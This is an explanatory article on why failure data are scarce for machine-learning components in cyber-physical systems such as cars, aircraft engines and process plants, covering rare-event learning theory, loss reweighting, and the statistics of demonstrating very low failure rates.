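# Scarcity of failure data in machine learning for cyber-physical systems

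## Cyber-physical systems and why their failure records are thin

In a cyber-physical system, such as a car, aircraft, power grid, water-treatment plant or surgical robot, software senses and controls physical equipment. Sensors measure the equipment's state, software works out a response, and valves, brakes or motors carry it out. Then the sensors measure again. *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines these as systems whose computational and physical parts together determine how they behave.

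Many such systems now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. These components often handle perception, such as finding pedestrians in a car's camera images. GE Aerospace uses a perception tool to help technicians choose which photographs of turbine blades to review during engine maintenance; the company says this halves inspection time. Learned components also make predictions, such as where the vehicles around a self-driving car will be a few seconds later. *A Framework for an ML-Based Predictive Turbofan Engine Health Model* (2025) describes models that predict the gas temperature in an aircraft engine's turbine at take-off, a sign of wear, with a typical error of 4 to 6 °C.

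Learned components can also take part in control. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, describes a typical self-driving car in which engineers may build the control module with conventional methods, machine learning or both. In process plants, learned components commonly detect faults. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, trained a detector for a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensor and actuator channels, using only recordings of normal operation. Models can also estimate remaining useful life, which is how much longer a machine can run before it fails or needs maintenance. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) estimates this for the compressors that supply air to an airliner's cabin and anti-icing systems.

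Good results for one component do not show that the whole system is safe. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that information can change or disappear at each step from sensors through perception and planning to physical action.

### How safety engineering thins the record

A system is safety-critical if its failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Engineers have become very good at preventing such failures, which is largely why failure data, meaning recorded examples of a system failing or nearly failing, are scarce. For example, the National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

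Safety engineers start by listing the ways the system could cause harm. They estimate how likely and how severe each one is, then change the design until the remaining risk falls below a level that society tolerates. The most thorough remedy is to remove the hazard. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives the example of an airship that flies without hydrogen. The logs of such airships will never contain a hydrogen fire.

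When engineers cannot remove a hazard, they put protective layers between the fault and the accident. They make parts stronger than the expected load requires and fit devices that leave the system safe when something breaks, such as fuses, boiler safety valves and the dead man's switch on a train. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (Scaramuzza and Tamburri, 2026) studies a remotely operated underwater vehicle that buries power cables for offshore wind farms. An arm on the vehicle pushes the cable into the seabed and retracts if the force on the cable passes a safety limit. The log then shows a load peak and a retraction, but not the cable damage that might have followed. Scaramuzza and Tamburri therefore trained their model to predict the load peaks, up to three minutes ahead. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The predictions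 are useful to the crew, but the score measures how well the model predicts a precursor of damage, and the data cannot show how often that precursor would have led to damage.

Maintenance also limits the failure record, because crews aim to replace components before they fail, either on a schedule or when sensor readings suggest wear. Airliner engines, for example, go to the workshop after several thousand flights or several years, and crews replace the parts with a limited life there. The resulting records are censored, meaning that they stop before failure. Researchers have often used simulated data instead. *A Framework for an ML-Based Predictive Turbofan Engine Health Model* surveyed 62 papers on forecasting the condition of gas turbines and found that 82.3 percent relied on simulated data.

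Operators, too, keep machines away from dangerous states. Before a cable-burying project, engineers use a model of the soil to set a cautious speed for the vehicle. Scaramuzza and Tamburri report that on one cable, actual productivity was 56 percent higher than the model had predicted. In a process plant, automatic controllers do much of this by holding temperatures, pressures and flows within set bands. Apartsin and Aperstein note that most of the record comes from a few steady regimes, with little from start-up, shutdown and rare manoeuvres. Data on unusual but healthy operation is therefore scarce as well, and a detector can easily mistake such operation for a fault.

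Engineers cannot cause accidents on public roads or in working plants to collect failure data. They can deliberately damage machines on a test rig, but *Scarce Data in Intelligent Technical Systems* (Holst and Lohweg, 2022) describes running a machine in fault states as either costly or infeasible. No test campaign could cover every combination of component, operating regime and surrounding conditions. Fleet owners cannot simply wait for failures either because, according to *SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026), repairing equipment only after it fails is often unacceptable where safety is at stake.

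Failure data are scarce partly because of who owns them. According to *Marine Engine Fault Dataset* (2026), public fault data from ships are limited both because failures are rare and because ownership of the data is split between shipowners, operators, manufacturers and service firms, which worry about confidentiality, liability and cybersecurity. The aircraft compressor study had complete records from entry into service to final removal, gathered through a health-monitoring system of the manufacturer, Collins Aerospace, but it describes such access as unusual. Data-sharing agreements could make more of the existing records available, but they would not add data on failures that never occurred.

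Each improvement in safety also makes further examples of failure harder to collect. If a fleet suffers 100 failures of one kind in a year and a redesign prevents nine out of ten, engineers then collect about ten examples a year. A second improvement of the same size reduces that to about one. The fleet is then a hundred times safer in this respect, but collecting 100 examples would take about a century. Learned components add to this effect, since a good fault detector prompts the repair that prevents the fault. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) adds that good tuning or training makes failures "rarer and less expected". The remaining failures are then likely to be ones that earlier examples did not help anyone foresee.

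### Four kinds of missing data

It matters what exactly is missing, because more data of the usual sort will fill some gaps and leave others as they were.

Engineers may understand a failure well and still have too few examples of it. In *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*, Ameri, Montana and colleagues studied data from 138 Rolls-Royce engines in airline service over more than three years. They estimated that genuine anomalies made up well under 1 percent of real fleet data. Machine-learning researchers call this class imbalance, a large difference in the number of training examples between categories. Even the faults they could label were economic ones, which raise fuel and maintenance costs without threatening the aircraft. Examples of dangerous faults are presumably much rarer. Still, collecting data from a larger fleet over a longer period will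 yield more examples of any failure that continues to occur.

Data can also be scarce for familiar objects in unusual conditions. Driving datasets contain many stop signs, but few in thick fog or seen through a dirty lens. Counting examples per category would not reveal this shortage, because the total for stop signs is high. The number of combinations of object, weather, light and position grows much faster than anyone can collect examples, so engineers have to decide which combinations to look for.

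Some failure modes have never been seen. The National Academies call environments such as public roads "open worlds", in which a system will meet new objects and new kinds of vehicle even while it operates under the conditions its designers intended. They also describe a paradox. Once engineers collect an example of something new, they will usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer new. Engineers can vary the size, colour and speed of known vehicles and hope that whatever is new resembles one of the variations, but they cannot sample from a category they have not thought of.

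The last kind of missing data is an outcome hidden by an intervention. A safety driver takes the wheel, a mechanic replaces a bearing, or the cable-burying arm retracts. The log records the intervention, but nobody knows for certain whether harm would have followed without it. More logs of this sort do not help much, because each one stops at the intervention. Missing outcomes can also distort data that seem healthy. Ameri and colleagues treat every unlabelled engine reading as normal, but acknowledge that some may contain faults that maintenance staff have not yet found or reported.

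Holst and Lohweg divide scarce industrial data differently, into six types. Their "undersampled" data correspond to having too few examples of a known failure, and their "non-representative" data cover both unusual conditions and unseen failure modes. The closest match for hidden outcomes, though a looser one, is data "without context", which includes unlabeled data. Their scheme also includes missing sensors, gaps in time and drift, which can affect a system even when failures are plentiful.

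### Training data as a specification

An engineer can design a conventional component to handle an event that has never happened. A written requirement can state what the brakes must do if a pressure sensor stops responding, and a programmer can implement and test that rule without a recorded case of the failure. For a learned component, training examples replace the written requirement. The National Academies treat this as the central difference between the two, writing that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Nobody can collect every possible input, such as every pairing of a camera image with a scan from a lidar (a laser range sensor), so the specification is always incomplete and doesn't cover situations missing from the data.

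Engineers rely on an assumption of smoothness, which is that if an input lies between two training examples, the component's response should lie between its responses to those two. The National Academies concede that this is difficult for some learning algorithms. The assumption also helps little far from any example, where a rare failure is likely to be. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that the output there depends entirely on the algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. Engineers did not choose that output, and no data support it. These regions are hard to identify in camera and lidar data because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel. Liu and Feng, who research automated driving, call the combination of rare events and high-dimensional data the curse of rarity.

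Developers often collect data without a specification in mind. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports the view of computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business, gathered in a different setting from the one in which the system will work. The committee would have engineers divide the intended conditions of use into scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and state how much data the component needs for each one and how much the data must vary. Engineers would also require lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. This should help with sparse examples and unusual conditions, which engineers can list, but not with failure modes that nobody has imagined, which will be missing from both the list and the data.

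The National Academies report that the best image-recognition algorithm is 97.0 percent accurate on ImageNet, a standard test in which software names the object in a photograph. They compare this with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. Taken literally, 97 percent accuracy means errors 30 million times more frequent than the requirement allows. Frueh quotes George Pappas, who chaired the committee, making the same comparison with a machine-learning accuracy of 95 or 97 percent.

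That ratio is hard to interpret because ImageNet accuracy counts errors per photograph, while the report gives no unit for its one-in-a-billion target. Aviation usually counts failures per hour of flight. A car's camera also captures the same pedestrian in many successive images, and the car may recover from one mistake or repeat it in all of them. The comparison does support the committee's more modest conclusion that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. Designers have to reach the target at the level of the whole system, for example with radar that still works when the camera fails, or with a component that can flag its uncertain outputs. They then have to show that the system meets the target, which takes an enormous amount of testing when the target is this strict.

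### Operating conditions and distribution shift

Safety engineers can also reduce the problem by restricting a system to an operational design domain, a stated set of operating conditions such as places, weather and speeds. A driving system might be restricted to motorways, in daylight and good weather. Frueh quotes Pappas as saying that safety engineers restrict the domain to achieve a certain level of safety, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works in every environment. A restriction protects people only if the system can detect when it has left the domain. The motorway system would need to detect fog, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will also make errors.

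Inside the domain, the situations in the training data may still differ from those the system encounters in use. This difference is called distribution shift, and many safety guarantees assume that there is none. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) states the assumption precisely: observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data engineers used to train and calibrate the model.

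The National Academies give three causes of distribution shift. The first is incomplete coverage, where the system enters a part of its operational design domain that the training data left out. The second is simulation. Engineers often use it when real examples of a dangerous situation are hard to collect, but a simulated scene never matches a real one exactly. The third is a change in how often situations occur. Statistical learning tends to reduce errors on common cases by allowing more on rare ones, so the overall error rate rises if the rare cases become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at another hospital with a very different mix of patients.

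Shift can happen quickly or slowly. The National Academies describe racing drones with learned control that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew them after the organisers changed the track slightly. For aircraft engines, the change takes years. Ameri and colleagues calculate that only 45 percent of the 2024 fleet would have matched the training data of a model trained in 2018, because of modifications, production changes and ageing, and that the model would have had to cover more than twice the range of routes. Old failure records also lose some of their value, since they describe engines and conditions that are becoming less common.

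The National Academies committee proposes a continuous loop in which operators detect new situations, collect data on them, and retrain and recheck the component. The loop relies on detectors that recognise a new situation or a departure from the intended domain. These detectors work only if the training data already vary in all the ways that matter, and the committee concludes that nobody can check this before the system goes into use.

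## What rare events do to learning in theory

Training a learned component means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its average loss on the training examples small. The loss is a formula that measures how far the component's output is from the correct answer. In the basic method, every example counts equally, however much harm a mistake on it would do.

Suppose that one example in a million shows a person lying in the road, and that a classifier has a loss of 10 on these examples and an average loss of 0.1 on the rest. Under the loss that classifiers commonly use, a loss of 10 means the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Yet these examples raise the average loss by only 0.00001, or a hundredth of 1 percent. A tiny improvement in recognising ordinary cars would lower the average by more, so if the two aims conflict,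 training will favour recognising cars.

A large neural network often has enough parameters to fit every training example, including the rare ones, without fitting the common ones less well. Whether training finds such a fit depends on how the training algorithm searches for parameters, and rarity also makes that search harder.

### The gradient and the curse of rarity

The program searches in small steps. At each step, it calculates how much the average loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. These rates of change form the gradient, and the program moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Using millions of examples for every step would take too long, so the program averages the gradients of a random batch. This estimate is correct on average but differs from batch to batch. Its variance, the average squared distance from the true gradient, measures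 this variation, or noise.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, analyse how rarity affects this estimate. They divide the examples into critical ones, which occur with probability p, and normal ones. The ordinary estimate averages the gradients of all examples in the batch. Their critical-only estimate sets the gradient of every normal example to zero but still divides by the full batch size.

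Liu and Feng's theorem requires the gradients of normal examples to cancel out on average, so that these examples have no net effect on the parameters. It also requires squared gradients to be on average as large for critical examples as for all examples together. Under these assumptions, both estimates are correct on average, but the critical-only estimate has a variance at least 10ʳ times smaller. Here r is the rarity of the critical events, which Liu and Feng define as −log₁₀ p, where p is the events' probability, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6.

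The proof is short. Take a single parameter and let Y be its gradient on a randomly drawn example. Let B be 1 if the example is critical and 0 if it is normal, so the critical-only estimate averages YB where the ordinary one averages Y. Write E for the average over all possible examples and μ for the true gradient, E(Y). Since normal examples add nothing to the average, E(YB) also equals μ. The assumption about squared gradients gives E(Y²B) = p·E(Y²). A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, so:

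Var(YB) = E(Y²B) − μ² = p·E(Y²) − μ² ≤ p·E(Y²) − p·μ² = p·Var(Y)

The inequality holds because p is at most 1. Averaging over a batch of n examples divides both variances by n, so their ratio stays the same. The ordinary variance is therefore at least 1/p = 10ʳ times the critical-only variance.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and batches of 1,000, the factor is a million. Only about one batch in 1,000 contains a critical example. In the other 999, the ordinary estimate consists entirely of noise from normal examples, while the critical-only estimate is zero. Suppose for simplicity that every critical example has the same gradient, g, in some parameter. The true gradient is then a millionth of g. The typical error is about 32,000 times the true gradient for the ordinary estimate and about 32 times for the critical-only estimate. The critical-only error is smaller by a factor of a thousand, the square root of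 a million, but a single batch is still far too small. Reducing the typical error to the size of the true gradient would take about 1/p examples (a million) with the critical-only estimate and 1/p² (a trillion) with the ordinary one.

A million examples contain one critical example on average. The theorem therefore describes how to discard noise, but engineers still have to find the critical examples. An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), gives the average US driver's crash rate as 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per mile. At that rate, collecting 1,000 crashes takes more than 500 million miles.

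### What "exponential" means here

Liu and Feng write that the variance of the gradient estimate could increase exponentially with rarity. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which Liu and Feng co-wrote, repeats the point. Because rarity, r, is a logarithm, exponential growth in r is growth in proportion to 1/p. When an event becomes ten times rarer, the factor becomes ten times larger. The 2022 version gives the factor directly as 1/p. The older "curse of dimensionality" is exponential in a stronger sense. Mapping an unknown function on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 takes about ten points for one variable and ten billion for ten.

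It is also doubtful that the variance increases at all. Liu and Feng conclude that it does by assuming that the critical-only variance stays about the same as events become rarer. But their critical-only estimate draws its examples from ordinary data, and under their own second assumption its variance falls in proportion to p unless the gradients grow. The ordinary variance then stays roughly constant while the true gradient shrinks. In the example above, making the event ten times rarer would leave the noise unchanged and cut the signal to a tenth. The practical difficulty is the same, and the 2022 version mentions the falling signal-to-noise ratio.

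### How realistic the assumptions are

The assumption that normal examples have no net effect suits Liu and Feng's intended application, dense reinforcement learning. In this application, a program learns to steer the traffic around a self-driving car so that it endangers the car during testing, and uneventful driving contains almost nothing that helps with this task. A pedestrian detector, however, learns mostly from ordinary street scenes. For the detector, the assumption becomes reasonable only late in training, once it has learned those scenes and their gradients no longer point in a consistent direction.

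Liu and Feng point out that the assumption about squared gradients is most plausible at the start of training, because the parameters are still random and the size of a gradient has little to do with whether the example is critical. Later, a network that has fitted the normal examples will have small gradients on them and large ones on the critical examples it still gets wrong. The same derivation then gives a factor of 1/s, where s is the share of the total squared gradient that comes from critical examples. If gradients are 100 times larger on critical examples than on normal ones, their squares are 10,000 times larger, so s is about 1 percent and the guaranteed factor falls from a million to about 100.

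In ordinary training on labelled examples, then, the two assumptions tend to hold at different stages. Liu and Feng say that neither has to hold exactly. That is fair for the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on the assumption about squared gradients.

Someone also has to decide which examples are critical. According to the 2022 version, training a car to avoid crashes requires examples of near misses as well as crashes. Not every moment of a crash recording is critical, since the danger may begin only with another driver's sudden manoeuvre. The critical examples are usually unknown in advance, and Liu and Feng say that how to construct an estimate from them alone is an open question.

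### Noise from common examples

Both assumptions can hold at once if common examples stay noisy however well the network has learned them. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) analyses such a case, motivated by self-driving systems that imitate recorded drivers. A driver may have several safe choices, such as merging left or right, but the recording shows only one. Even when a network has correctly learned that both are equally likely, each recording pushes it towards the choice that driver made. The pushes cancel on average, but each one moves the parameters at random.

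The model is a neural network with a single hidden layer, trained on one example at a time. Nine times out of ten, it receives a variant of one common example, labeled with either of two correct answers with equal probability. The rest are many different rare examples, each with one correct answer.

To learn a rare example that appears with probability p, the network has to move its parameters in one particular direction. After T steps the example has appeared about pT times and pushed the same way each time, so the signal is proportional to pT. The common examples produce a random walk, which moves a distance of about √T in T steps. Their pushes spread over the d dimensions of the input, so only about 1/√d of each push falls in the rare example's direction, and the noise is about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about p√(Td), which reaches 1 after about 1/(dp²) steps.

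With d = 1,000 and p = 10⁻⁴, learning the example takes about 100,000 steps, in which it appears ten times. With p = 10⁻⁶, it takes a billion steps, in which the example appears 1,000 times. Making the example 100 times rarer multiplies the number of steps by 10,000, because the network needs 100 times as many appearances to distinguish it from the noise. Apart from the factor d, this is the same 1/p² scaling as for the ordinary gradient estimate above.

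A driving system faces many rare situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank them by frequency and assume that the probability of the i-th is proportional to i^(−β), a pattern called Zipf's law that word frequencies roughly follow. The network learns the more frequent situations first. Its remaining error, ε, is the combined probability of the situations it has not yet learned, and this shrinks slowly when β is close to 1. The number of training steps is then proportional to (1/ε)^(2β/(β − 1)). Cutting the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many steps when β = 2, where the exponent is 4, and ten billion times as many when β = 1.25, where the exponent is 10.

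Noise causes only part of this slowness. Even a network that could learn each situation from a single appearance would have to wait about 1/p steps to see it. That wait alone gives exponents of 2 and 5, and noise doubles both exponents.

The argument is a calculation about a simplified network, and no training runs confirm it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks fare even worse. The noise could also fade during training, because in the ideal solution they describe, the hidden units that recognise rare examples are switched off for the common one and receive no gradient from it. The noise can therefore disturb such a unit only until it has specialised.

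A larger limitation is that the model excludes generalisation. The labels of its rare examples can be random, so learning one does not help with the next. Liu and Feng similarly assume that ordinary driving contributes nothing to learning about critical events. Real situations often have more in common. A pedestrian in a carnival costume still has legs and walks, so a network that recognises ordinary pedestrians may recognise this one. Liu and Feng observe that people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and they see promise in models that have learned from large amounts of text and images. The theory applies most strongly to failures that resemble nothing else in the data.

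### Checking the scaling exponent

Mobileye, which published Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's article, develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and the article ends by referring readers to the company's own approach to the problem. Mobileye therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that collecting more data is not enough. That interest does not affect the derivation, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to look closely at the article's one empirical result.

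That result is the "Chinchilla law", a formula for how language models improve with size and training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite it for the claim that error is proportional to T^(−α), where T is the number of training examples and α is below 0.1. Even with α = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), gives a much higher exponent for data, 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the measurements from a published chart and obtained about 0.37. They trace much of the difference to fitting software that had stopped too early. An older formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) does have a data exponent just below 0.1, at 0.095. *Resolving Discrepancies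 in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also reports an exponent of about 0.1, but for the amount of computation, which grows with both model size and data.

These exponents belong to different formulas. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the loss can fall towards zero. Hoffmann and colleagues include a floor of 1.69 that no amount of text can remove, and their exponent of 0.28 describes only the part of the loss above the floor that comes from limited data. Reducing that part a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data, or about 300,000 times as much with the refitted exponent. Both increases are enormous, but far smaller than 10²⁰.

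None of the formulas supports extrapolating that far. Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of data by a factor of about 1,000. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when model size and data are far out of proportion. On one set of training runs, combining features of both formulas reduced the error in predicting the largest runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent.

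The correction does not affect the estimate of 1/(dp²) steps, but it weakens the claim that real systems already learn as slowly as the model with β = 1.25, because an exponent of 0.28 would correspond to a β of about 2.3, a much lighter tail. The exponents also describe text prediction, and a driving system's error rate could follow a different curve.

### Reweighting, oversampling and interpolation

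Engineers can make rare examples count for more in the average loss by reweighting or resampling the data. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a weight, usually inversely proportional to how common its class is. In a dataset with 1,000 healthy records for every faulty one, each faulty record then counts as much as 1,000 healthy ones. Oversampling has a similar effect by drawing the rare records more often, and undersampling by leaving out common ones. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) gives the classical justification for reweighting, which is that with unlimited data it leads to the best average accuracy across classes, where each class counts equally regardless of its size.

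The weights make the failure recordings count for more, but they add no information. Suppose a plant has ten recordings of a valve failure, all made in winter. With a weight of 100,000 each, they count as much as a million normal recordings, but the component still has no example of the valve failing in summer. If a technician mislabelled one of the ten, the weight magnifies that mistake too.

Weighting rare events more heavily leaves the gradient noisy. When an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶, a batch of 1,000 contains it about once in 1,000 batches, with or without weights. When it does appear, a weight of a million makes that one example count about 1,000 times as much as the other 999 combined, and the parameters take a very large step. Oversampling spreads the effect more evenly across batches, but it shows the network the same few examples repeatedly.

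Engineers can also create synthetic examples by interpolating between two recordings of the same fault, adding to the first some fraction of the difference between them. If each recording consists of a temperature, a pressure and a vibration level, the result may well be a realistic fault of intermediate severity. But interpolating halfway between two camera images produces an unrealistic double exposure. The only information interpolation adds is the engineers' assumption that anything between two faults is also a fault. It can help when that assumption is right, but it will not produce a failure with a different cause.

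All these methods need at least some examples of the failure. *How to Do Machine Learning with Small Data?* (2023), a review of industrial applications, lists imbalanced data and rare events as separate challenges, though it notes that its categories may overlap. In its description of rare-event detection, the training set contains only normal records, so there are no failure records to reweight. The detector learns a model of normal operation and flags whatever fits it poorly.

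### Reweighting in deep networks

Reweighting was developed for simpler models than today's neural networks. A straight line cannot fit curved data everywhere, and the weights on the training examples determine where it fits badly. A large network may be able to fit every training example, in which case there are no such errors for the weights to shift.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how class weights affect networks trained to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs. They trained on 5,000 images of each and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed on the label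 of a test image. Agreement was no higher, at 78 percent, among models that differed only in their random starting parameters.

Once a network has classified every training example correctly, further training mainly widens the gap between the classes. In simple networks, the boundary settles where the gap is widest, which depends on where the nearest examples lie and not on how much weight they have. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

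Byrd and Lipton also trained networks on deliberately unbalanced sets of cat and dog images. The networks favoured the larger class, and weighting the loss did not correct this. Removing examples from a class changed the predictions, so they suggest undersampling as an alternative when the dataset is large enough. But with ten recorded failures, a balanced set would contain only ten normal records, far too few to represent normal operation.

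However, Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some of their influence in training with either a penalty on large parameters or batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Training can also end before the effect fades. When they adapted an existing language model to a new task, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas engineers usually stop after three or four. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) cites other researchers' findings that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones, and that a modified loss function can restore their influence.

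To examine the early phase of training more closely, Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without weighting, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weighting, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

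They then derived the pattern in a simplified mathematical model. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the last distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the first. That is about three times as long for R = 10 and 1,000 times as long for R = 1,000,000. Suitable weights reduce the ratio to at most √2, or about 1.4, for any R. The weights do not change the end result of training. The model uses the whole training set at every step, so it leaves out the effect of batches that contain no rare examples. It also describes only how a network fits its training data, not how well it handles new cases.

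Reweighting can make a network learn rare classes earlier in training, and engineers can benefit by stopping training at the right moment. To find that moment, they need separate test data with enough rare examples to measure the network's progress on them. When failures are very scarce, holding some back for testing leaves even fewer for training.

### From a thousand to one to a million to one

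Most of this research concerns mild imbalances. Liu and Feng write that existing methods usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, whereas the ratios in safety-critical perception for driving often exceed a million to one. The 2022 version explains how the ratio can get so large. A car's software may miss a pedestrian in a single camera frame without consequence, and it takes a run of errors to cause a crash. If the software missed the pedestrian in 1 percent of frames and the errors were independent, three misses in a row would have a probability of one in a million. Consecutive frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster and such runs are more common than this calculation suggests, which is why the million is best read as an order of magnitude.

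The number of distinct rare examples matters more than the ratio of common examples to rare ones. A million records contain about 1,000 failures at a ratio of 1,000 to one, but only about one at a million to one. At a million to one, a billion records would contain about 1,000 failures, which may be enough to learn from if they differ enough. Some industrial faults are common enough for rebalancing to be worth trying. These probably include the engine anomalies that Ameri and colleagues studied, since even a small share of such a large fleet record amounts to many examples. With a single recorded failure, no choice of weights can separate the conditions that caused it from those that happened to be present.

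## How much evidence a very low failure rate requires

Unlike training, demonstrating reliability does not require examples of failure. If a machine runs long enough without failing, that is evidence that its failures are rare. The lower the required failure rate, the longer it must run.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability p and that the trials are independent. A trial might be an hour of flight, a mile of driving or an image in a test set. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers find the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5 percent chance, and reject anything higher:

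(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. If the true failure rate is 3/n or higher, the system will pass all n trials, and engineers will wrongly accept it, at most one time in 20.

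*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit or 340 years for a thousand units running day and night. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a system that just meets it still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

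### Test driving and the road death rate

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years.

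Even a good car could easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has only a 5 percent chance of passing. The chance is 22 percent for a car twice as safe and 74 percent for a car ten times as safe. Engineers can plan a test that allows one death, but it requires about 435 million miles.

A record with no failures also gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, engineers have to count failures, and a count of x has a relative uncertainty of about 1.96/√x at 95 percent confidence. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent therefore takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. If a car's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, a test of 5 billion miles has an even chance of showing that the car is safer, and a test of 11 billion miles has an 80 percent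 chance. If the car's rate is only 5 percent lower, an 80 percent chance requires 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the distances for them are much shorter:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
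| Miles to estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles for an 80 percent chance of showing a 20 percent improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the same share of crashes is fatal as with human drivers, and self-driving cars may crash in different ways. Kalra and Paddock add that their figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as fixed and known, but the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

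The software researcher Derek Jones objected to the assumption of 100 cars, calculating that 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, whereas Kalra and Paddock's fleet would need 400 years. His arithmetic is right, and large fleets have since driven much further than 100 test cars could. But Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify mass deployment before it happens. Records from 100,000 cars can show that the cars have been safe, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk. Aviation regulators likewise have to judge a new type of airliner before it has a record.

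### Rare hazards in a test set

The same limit applies to each rare hazard in a test set. Suppose three of the 100,000 road images in a test set show a person lying in the road, and a detector finds all three. If its true detection rate for such people is d, the chance of three successes is d³, which equals 5 percent when d is about 0.37, so the result is compatible with a detector that misses 63 percent of people lying in the road. (This calculation uses the exact formula because the approximation 3/n is useless for so few examples.) The detector may be right on 99.99 percent of all the images, but almost all of those images show no one lying in the road.

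Showing a detection rate of at least 99 percent requires 299 examples without a miss, and showing 99.9 percent requires about 3,000. The examples must be independent, so 300 frames from one video clip provide little more evidence than one example. The National Academies recommend verifying a learned component separately in every scenario. For a catalogue of 1,000 scenarios and a target of 99.9 percent, that requires about three million examples, including 3,000 of each very rare scenario.

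Engineers can also look for the examples on which a component is likely to fail. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adds test images that fill gaps in coverage, such as missing combinations of weather and lighting, and checks whether performance drops. Performance dropped for both components tested, one that recognises stop signs and one that finds railway tracks. The method is good at exposing weaknesses, but it does not measure the error rate in use, because the test set is chosen for its difficulty.

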